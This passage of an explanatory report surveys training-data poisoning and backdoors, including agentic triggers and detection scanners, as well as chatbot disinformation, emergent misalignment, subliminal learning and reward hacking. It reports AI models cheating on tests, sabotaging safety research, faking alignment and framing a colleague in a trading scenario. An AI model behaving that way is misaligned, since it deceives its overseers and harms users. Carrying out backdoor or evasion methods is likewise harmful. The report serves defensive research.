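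Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. The researchers treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and trained the models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 examples were enough to bring the rate below 30%. Safety training might remove a backdoor for harmful requests in the same way, since developers already train models to refuse such requests. It is less clear what would happen to a backdoor that triggers a behaviour developers had not thought to train against.

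Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested one such behaviour, in which a backdoor makes an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The trigger was either a rare string, which the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, or ordinary text that might already be on the target's computer. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any of them contained the malicious command.

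| Parameters | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the figures look high. By the formula used for the image generators, a 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts implies an average of at least 8% per attempt. That is still alarming for an agent that works all day. Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and their scores on normal tests did not reveal the backdoor.

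These results took about 500,000 poisoned documents, whereas Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with 250. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model's success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents did. The comparison is imperfect because Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before post-training, but it suggests that training a model to take a dangerous action requires much more poisoned data. Hu and colleagues did not test the ordinary trigger with fewer documents, so the minimum it needs is unknown.

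Findings on the effect of model size also conflict. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted preference for one company over another. Before post-training, Graf and colleagues' largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's choice in 71.5% of cases, up from 52.5% without the poison. After post-training, it was less than three percentage points above a clean model, while their smallest model kept a difference of more than seven. The preference had no special trigger, so ordinary training may have overridden it more easily.

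### Finding a backdoor

A developer can look for poison in the data before training. Hu and colleagues think this will be difficult, because their most effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing and a filter would have to catch nearly all of them. Graf and colleagues suggest using information about where text came from. For example, a developer could discard comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or flag text that appeared only in the latest version of a page. These checks don't require anyone to recognise the poison, though discarding comments would remove many useful ones.

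A developer may fail to remove poisoned data even when they know exactly what to look for. The attack by Draganov and colleagues survived 11 defences applied to the data, including a filter given a full description of the attack and a defence that paraphrased every answer. Tests of the finished models sometimes detected the attack.

Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. This is an advantage only if the inspection works. In February, Microsoft (2026) announced research on a scanner for open-weight models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) explains that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner tries to extract some of them from the model. It then looks for unusual internal activity when a suspected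 trigger is present.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. If nearly all the models on a public site are clean, even a much lower rate could make most alarms false, as happened with Amazon's scan. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) also found a case where memorisation revealed very little. The trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, and only one of 512 random outputs from the model related to it.

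The scanner needs access to the model's weights. It can't repair a poisoned model, so AI News says the main option is to discard it. That is easy for a company choosing among free models but expensive for the developer that paid for the training.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to compare methods of detecting backdoors. No method reliably found every backdoor. The most successful one simply added candidate triggers, one at a time, to a set of prompts and measured how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. It found the trigger whenever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among roughly 24,000 candidates and knew which behaviour to look for. A defender searching for an unknown three-word phrase, with that many candidates for each word, would face nearly 14 trillion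 combinations.

Attackers can also adapt to a detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads part of the trigger from a model's weights without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of 16 that the attacker had stored differently. Yan, Mo and colleagues likewise warn in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that high scores on standard tests may not carry over to real attacks.

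Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controlling what an agent can do. A company can run it in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and require a person to approve risky commands. These precautions work whatever the trigger, because the agent still has to carry out the harmful action. They are less useful when the harm is in the model's answers. A researcher told Fortune that a poisoned model might become less helpful to people who speak a certain language, which would be harder to detect than a model that stopped responding. A more extreme possibility is a "secret loyalty", where an advanced system covertly helps someone seize power. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a tentative research note, proposes work to prevent this.

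### The Pravda network

The best-known alleged poisoning campaign involves the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the sites seemed to target chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

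The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. The audit used 15 false claims spread by the network, according to a copy in the AI Incident Database. Gizmodo reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of their answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods it had picked from the network, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots repeat propaganda in general.

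The audit doesn't establish that the network's articles were in the models' training data, although Gizmodo wrote that the ten largest models had incorporated them and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* made a similar claim. Many chatbots search the web while answering and add the pages they find to the model's prompt, so they can repeat an article that was never in their training data. Seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles, which suggests that they found them through live search. Some of the false claims may also have been too recent for training, since the audit covered material published as late as February 2025.

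Academic researchers later ran their own audit, which they described as preliminary and narrow. They attributed chatbots' use of these sites largely to live search and a lack of reliable coverage, and warned against overstating the threat of manipulation. When few reputable outlets have written about an obscure claim, a search may return mostly the sites that invented it. Lawfare calls this a "data void" and attributes some errors to such gaps and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

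Live search explains the published evidence better than training does, although the network may also have influenced some models' training. Repeating the questions with search switched off would help separate the two effects. Thin coverage and deliberate manipulation can occur together, because a propagandist will have most success on subjects that few others write about.

Later cases also suggest that chatbots pick up planted claims through search rather than training. Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists on a personal website and put himself first. Leading chatbots were repeating it in less than 24 hours, far too soon for a developer to have trained a new model on it.

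In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Demos drew attention to false material that chatbots find on credible-looking sites when they search. Removing these pages from pretraining data would not stop chatbots from finding them, so companies would also need to be more careful about which search results their chatbots rely on.

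### Poison Fountain

Some opponents of AI want to make models worse in general rather than insert a backdoor. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to corrupted data. The data includes computer code with subtle mistakes, according to SC Media. Futurism repeats an anonymous source's claim to The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

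SC Media says that the project took inspiration from research in which small amounts of poison did significant damage. But the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues affected the model only after a trigger, and otherwise left it working normally. Making a model worse at everything is a different task. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a share $\varepsilon$ of its training data is corrupted. The relative increase $\Delta$ approximately followed

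$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ are positive numbers that vary with the model's size and the length of its training. The damage therefore depends on the poisoned share of the data, so a fixed number of bad files does less harm as the dataset grows. To corrupt even 0.1% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, Poison Fountain would have to get 10 billion tokens of faulty material past the developer's filters.

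Public efforts of this kind may have more influence on search. A Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI has attracted 46,000 followers since January 2026. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

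## Harmful behaviour learned from lawful data and newer training methods

Data poisoning involves an attacker, but a model can also learn harmful behaviour from data that nobody planted. The developer may be legally entitled to use this data, and filters for abuse, weapons research or hate speech may not flag it. Because of how models generalise, fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of one kind can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations.

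### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in early 2025 on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security hole, with no warning about it. The code in one answer copied a file as requested, then gave every user of the computer permission to change it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and the work that followed.

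The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. When a user wrote that they were fed up with their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when asked for its thoughts on AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what people want from it.

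To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and collected many answers to each. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning, but did so 20% of the time afterwards. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly changed.

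Three comparison datasets helped to narrow down the cause. The first contained secure code written in answer to the same requests, and training on it did not have this effect. The second contained examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Training on these made the model comply more often but left its other answers normal, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most such requests. In the third, the user asked for the same insecure code, for instance to teach a class on security. This also seemed to produce a normal model, although a reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told this dataset from the harmful one. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content.

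Later tests showed that the classroom dataset was not as harmless as it had seemed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on GPT-4.1 with questions worded like the training requests, including a remark about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never under the ordinary test. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

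Insecure code is lawful to own and would pass most content filters, but a program that checks code for security holes would catch much of it. Other researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice, which an expert could spot. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, describes a harder case for reviewers. When models were fine-tuned on two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological, 5.88% and 4.52% of their coherent answers, respectively, counted as misaligned. Another team had reported 4.01% for insecure code. Either harmless data can also cause misalignment, or the test counts some merely odd answers as misaligned.

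Companies that let customers fine-tune their models often check the uploaded data, but customers can evade these checks.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared these patterns before and after fine-tuning and found that one, which they called the "toxic persona", had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, this pattern is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

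Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. If fine-tuning rewards bad advice, the model can reduce the penalty simply by acting more like a character who would give it. That character's other habits then show up in answers about marriage or politics. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns and found stories about villains and domination. Nearly all such text is lawful. Removing it would take out a good deal of fiction, and the experiment with 4chan posts suggests that a model trained without it might be harder to correct.

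Safety training doesn't seem to cause the problem. Betley and colleagues also produced it in a base model, and Wang and colleagues produced it in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests.

The harm does not spread evenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which questions would get bad answers from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) describes a more regular pattern. If $p$ is the share of unsafe answers on the subject used in training, such as medicine, and $q$ is the share on another subject, such as home repairs, then approximately

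$$\Phi^{-1}(q)\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. For a given pair of subjects, the slope $\beta$ was about the same for different models, sizes and training settings. A developer who adjusts the usual settings therefore moves along the line, and gets less spread only by teaching the model less of the intended behaviour. Confining the changes to the later layers of the network did reduce the slope.

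Wang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers in a dataset of 6,000 examples. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code the threshold was 75%. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurd advice, and subtle mistakes are harder for reviewers to notice.

All these percentages depend on the test. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the misalignment rate for the same answers changes substantially with the judge or cut-off used, and that a single rate can make a model that has become less capable look malicious. It proposes measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, alongside capability, and comparing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. Several teams have reproduced the basic effect, so it is probably real, but a figure such as 20% comes from one model's answers to eight questions.

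### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Betley and colleagues had also fine-tuned GPT-4o on lists of numbers written by a model instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, especially when the questions resembled the training data. The lists were full of numbers like 666 and 911, so a careful reviewer could have noticed something odd. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that contains no such clue. They called this subliminal learning.

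The experiment uses distillation. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only answers made up of correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a student model on them. The student starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it names owls more often than before. A second student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, serves as the control. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could also pass to a student, and that traits could pass through code and written reasoning as well as numbers.

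OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in the main experiments, so later researchers have relied on small open-weight models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained each student on 10,000 number lists. The effect varied widely. In the most striking case, a Qwen model trained on lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. For some animals, the student's preference fell. The French model Ministral showed almost no effect for any trait.

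*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) extended the experiment to five models and to cities and colours as well as animals. Related traits tended to increase together, and some often increased more than the teacher's own trait. A developer who tested only for the teacher's known preference could miss a larger change in a related trait.

### Why reading the data doesn't help

A person reading the lists would see only numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the lists of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick the right one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

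Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how such data can still carry a preference. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction. If $h(s, x)$ is that activity for instruction $s$ and request $x$, the average shift is

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}},x)-h(s_{\text{neutral}},x)\big]$$

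This shift makes the teacher talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. The student learns to pick numbers the same way, most easily by shifting its own activity in nearly the same direction. Because the student began as a copy of the teacher, that direction also represents cats in the student. The teacher's numbers stopped passing on the preference when the researchers removed the shift, and passed it on again when they removed the instruction and added the shift by hand.

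This also explains why the teacher and student usually need the same starting model. Unrelated models store concepts in different directions, so the side effect of "cats" on one model's numbers carries no information about cats for the other model. Blank and colleagues found that a Qwen model's shift helped to predict numbers written by Qwen, but shifts from another model, OLMo, made those predictions worse. For two models in the OLMo family, each model's shift did help to predict the other's output, so a company that distils one of its models into a close relative has more reason to worry than one that buys data from an unrelated model.

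A record of which model wrote the data, and which base model that model came from, can therefore be more useful to reviewers than the text itself. A teacher model unrelated to the student can still be unsafe, because bad behaviour can also pass through the visible content. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that if 1% of the distilled examples showed a model cheating on a task, the student learned to cheat, and the cheating resurfaced and increased during later reinforcement learning. A reviewer could in principle find those examples by checking each solution.

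### Does subliminal learning happen in ordinary training?

The strongest doubts concern a shortcut called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which many researchers and fine-tuning services use to save money. It leaves each original grid of weights $W_0$ alone and trains a small addition to it:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two narrow grids of numbers, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is weak at very low and very high ranks and disappears when training changes all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, though without such training their student models still learned some of the teacher's shift.

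The effect also depends on the surrounding text. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9%, but only when the conversation began with the same standard introduction as in training. The rate was 12.9% with no introduction. Surprisingly, calling the model "Claude" in that introduction strengthened the effect.

These results reduce the concern about subliminal learning for large laboratories that train all of a model's weights, but less so for the many companies that use LoRA. The standard introduction is also often present in real use. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how its service fine-tuned the models in the original study, where the effect was strong and consistent.

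### When clean data makes things worse

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where adding good data strengthened the effect of bad data, although developers often assume it will dilute it. In one experiment, a Qwen model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the student answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect.

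As a simplification, suppose the pull towards German is the sum of $a$, from the number task, and $b$, from the name Michael. The first 5,000 lists always combine the two, so they fix only the total $a+b$, and Clarke and colleagues think that training tends to put most of it on the task. That leaves $b$ too small to make the student use German in a normal conversation with Michael. The ordinary lists contain the task without any German, which pushes $a$ towards zero and leaves $b$ to account for the total. The name Michael then triggers German, a backdoor that neither part of the dataset creates alone.

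This undermines the sensible precaution of training a small test model on each new batch of data to see whether it misbehaves. When the total stayed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the lists coming from the German teacher, and fell to zero when all of them did. A developer would have to test the mixture it plans to use.

### Harmless facts that add up to a harmful persona

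In some datasets, each item is harmless alone but the combination is harmful. In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Many people like Wagner, and none of the answers named Hitler. The researchers mixed these questions with 3,000 ordinary examples, so the biographical ones made up about 3% of the training data.

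The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. The model behaved normally without that format. In later tests by Dubiński and colleagues that used it, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions.

A filter that judges one example at a time has no grounds for removing any of the 90. A person who read them together might guess the pattern, so this kind of data is easier to catch than the number lists, but somebody would first have to notice that the examples belong together. Facts in a prompt can also have a similar effect without any fine-tuning. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put similar facts into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. After about ten facts the model began to identify as Hitler, and its score for good behaviour on unrelated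 questions fell from about 92 to 53. The model had already learned who Hitler was in pretraining, and no developer would want to remove that history.

A model can also pick up a persona that isn't villainous. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names from an 1838 book, it began to write as if it lived in the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models until Clarke and colleagues linked the old names to a user called Michael and added modern bird names linked to other users. Qwen3-8B's rate of 19th-century answers to Michael then rose from 8.1% to 71.9%. The data came straight from the book, so subliminal learning can't explain this result.

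### Cheating learned during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own examples during training, so reviewers can't read them beforehand. If the scoring system has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it for a higher score than it would get by doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes some tests might make the program quit before the tests run.

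In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks with known loopholes. As the models learned to cheat, they also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to accept their developers' aims, although the training had rewarded none of these other behaviours. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises this work and reproduces part of it.

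Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would usually fail. They told the model about the loopholes, as Anthropic had. In most runs the model was soon cheating nearly all the time, and its misconduct in other tests rose along with the cheating. In one of those tests, the model played an AI trading assistant that could gain a larger role at its firm by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. The same rise in misconduct did not appear in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in models trained on the problems after the researchers had closed the loopholes.

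A reviewer who checked all 103 problems for illegal or dangerous content would find ordinary programming exercises, though trying to solve them might reveal that the tests were wrong. Developers therefore need to check the scoring as well as the text, and to read samples of the model's output during training.

Misconduct doesn't always spread this widely. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. But it had become more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, which the main test didn't cover. When they trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a scorer that rewarded bad advice, it did become broadly misaligned. Because a numerical score contains far less information than a written answer, they think the harmful persona was already in the model and easy to bring out.

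### Asking for the bad behaviour in advance

Developers can close the loopholes they find, but they will miss some. They can also use inoculation prompting, which takes little extra effort. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour or says it is acceptable, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. If the instruction explains the behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's general character.

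Two 2025 papers introduced the method under the same name, *Inoculation Prompting*. In a small demonstration, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model later kept almost all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. Tan and colleagues trained a model on the insecure-code data with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that instruction, the finished model rarely gave misaligned answers, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought them back, and prompts about writing code sometimes did too.

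Jose and Stastny report that inoculation was the most reliable of the remedies Anthropic tried for cheating models, and it worked in their own experiment. Their inoculated models still cheated, but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. However, in another replication in 2026, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. The difference might come from the models, the tasks or the wording of the instruction, but nobody has yet tested these separately.

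Inoculation can also create a new trigger. Dubiński and colleagues tested it on the Hitler data with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. In seven of ten training runs, the model said its name was Hitler at most 1% of the time without the instruction, down from 31%. With the instruction, it did so almost every time. Even a prompt telling it *never* to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the persona. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, and only prompts very close to it restored the persona.

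In real reinforcement learning, unlike in these tests, the model learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself, harmless prompts no longer triggered misalignment. The exact training instruction still triggered it in about 12% of answers, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers, but ordinary users are unlikely to type that instruction word for word.

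Jose and Stastny also tried to achieve the same effect with training data. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 lawful, artificial documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. After it learned to cheat, though, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents, and questions about its views had given no warning of this. All four runs with the documents had higher misconduct scores than the five runs without them, which would happen by chance about once in 126 times.

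### Small doses of good data

A misaligned model can often be repaired quickly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, even though insecure code had caused the misalignment.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such repairs can be misleading. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and the second round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. They tested only one model,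 so this doesn't overturn Wang and colleagues' result, but anyone measuring a repair should match the length and style of the good and bad answers.

Repairing a misaligned model can also leave misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. GPT-4o then looked almost normal on the standard questions, but when a prompt asked for answers formatted as a piece of code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. That rate is low, but GPT-4o had never given such answers before it was trained on insecure code.

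Mixing good and bad data from the start hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under the standard test and 22.3% of the time in the code format. In another dataset, only the fish recipes were poisonous. The model trained on it answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

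### Testing after each stage

Since neither the data nor a standard test reliably reveals these problems, developers have to test the model's behaviour repeatedly, and some of the prompts should resemble the training data. A developer that trained a model on recipes should ask it about cooking and fishing as well as politics. Testing after each stage also helps locate the cause, because a model that was normal before reinforcement learning and dishonest afterwards probably learned the dishonesty during that stage. A clean result at one stage doesn't rule out a problem, as Khalifa and Khan's cheating students show.

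A fair test also compares the trained model with the original. Some prompts make any model behave badly, and a developer could mistake this for a hidden trigger. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes a variant of inoculation prompting meant to leave fewer surprising triggers, uses a corrected measure. If $U(M,P)$ is how often model $M$ shows the unwanted behaviour under prompt $P$, $N$ is a neutral prompt and $M_0$ is the original model, the strength of the trigger is

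$$\big[U(M,P)-U(M,N)\big]-\big[U(M_0,P)-U(M_0,N)\big]$$

If a prompt raises the rate of harmful behaviour from 1% to 13% in the trained model and from 0% to 5% in the original, training accounts for 7 of the 12 percentage points by which the trained model's rate rose.

Looking inside the model may give an earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic-persona pattern became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the standard questions still revealed no misalignment. It was also more active in the model that cheated on real coding tasks but scored 0% on the main test. A developer can monitor such a pattern after every stage with little effort. Wang and colleagues' case was unusually easy, however, because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they leave open whether the method would detect a kind nobody had thought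 of.

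## Laws on the content of training data, and how they are checked

The American duty to report child abuse images applies to individual files, while other rules cover training data as a whole. A Chinese national standard limits how much illegal or harmful material a data source may contain and calls for developers to filter all the data they use. The EU's AI Act sets no such limit but requires developers to publish a description of their data, including how they removed illegal content. California requires a similar description.

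### China's 5% limit

The Chinese standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation. The standard's drafters came from universities, state bodies and some of the companies it covers, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

Before collecting data from a source, such as a web domain, a data supplier or a public dataset, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not collect from that source. It must check again after collecting, and may not train on a source that fails.

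The provider must then filter all the data it kept, for example with keyword lists, classifiers and manual spot checks. The 5% limit applies to each source before this filtering, not to the data that reaches the model. The provider therefore can't use a forum where 6% of posts are bad, even if the filter would have caught every one of them.

How strict the limit is depends on how the provider divides its data into sources. If a public dataset counts as one source and 2% of its pages are bad, the whole dataset passes, including any website in it where half the pages are bad. The same website would fail if the provider crawled it directly. The result also depends on the sample size, which the standard doesn't set for this check. If 8% of a site's pages are bad and the provider checks 100 pages, it will find five or fewer bad ones about 18% of the time and wrongly accept the site.

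A percentage limit also does not catch very rare material. The 5% limit is about 290,000 times the rate of confirmed child abuse images in Stanford's audit of LAION-5B, so the provider's filter has to find such images. Criminal law still applies to possessing them.

### Records and labelled examples

A provider that crawls the web must keep collection records, and assessors check those records for details such as timestamps and sources. A company that buys data must review the seller's evidence about where the data came from and whether it is safe. If the seller can't supply any, the company must not use the data. Using personal information requires the person's consent or another legal basis.

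The standard also covers datasets of links, such as LAION-5B. A provider that downloads the linked content must treat it as data it collected itself. For example, a developer that trained on the medical records found through LAION-5B would need its own collection records and a legal basis for using the medical data.

The rules are stricter for examples that people write or label. The people who do this work must be trained and pass an assessment, and they may not review their own work. The provider must manually check a sample from each batch of examples that teach the model a task. It must redo the batch if the sample contains mistakes, and discard the batch if the sample contains illegal and unhealthy information. At least one reviewer must approve each example meant to make the model safer.

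A careful accuracy check would probably catch the bad medical advice that caused emergent misalignment, but not the number lists used in subliminal learning, because they contain no mistakes.

### Which parts are binding

The "T" in the standard's code marks it as recommended, so departing from it is not an offence in itself. The binding rules are in China's laws and regulations, including its 2023 measures on generative AI. The standard supports the filing process for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has good reason to follow it. Two companion standards give more detail: GB/T 45652 covers pretraining and fine-tuning data, and GB/T 45674 covers labelling.

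Most provisions in the main text use "shall", which marks a requirement for anyone claiming to meet the standard. These include the 5% limit, the filtering of all data and regular inspection for backdoors. A few provisions, such as storing safety examples separately from other data, use "should" and are only recommendations. Both appendices are "for reference". One lists the risks to look for, and the other describes tests and pass marks that an assessor can use. The list of risks has more force than "for reference" suggests, because the main text uses it to explain what "illegal and unhealthy" means.

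The backdoor provision does not specify a method of inspection. Under the reference test, an assessor only has to read the provider's technical plans and its records of inspections and repairs. A company could run a weak scanner every month, file the results and pass. The drafters could hardly have done much better, since no method in the *ToxScreen* comparison reliably found every backdoor.

### What counts as "illegal and unhealthy"

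The list contains 29 risks in four groups. Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values. These include inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or occupation. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets. The last seven concern other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health.

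An essay arguing for Taiwan's independence would very likely count as bad material under this list, although publishing it is legal in most countries. A developer in Paris or San Francisco would have no legal reason to remove it. Two countries' filtering rules can therefore define "illegal content" quite differently, even where both cover child abuse and incitement to violence.

The 29 risks do not include knowledge of how to make weapons. The entry on terrorism covers *promoting* it, so a leaflet urging readers to build a bomb would count, but a peer-reviewed paper on designing viruses probably would not. An official could try to fit the paper under the broad entry on endangering national security, but a provider could still follow the list closely and keep nearly everything that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed. The list doesn't name child sexual abuse material either, though the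 entry on obscenity and a catch-all for other prohibited content would cover it.

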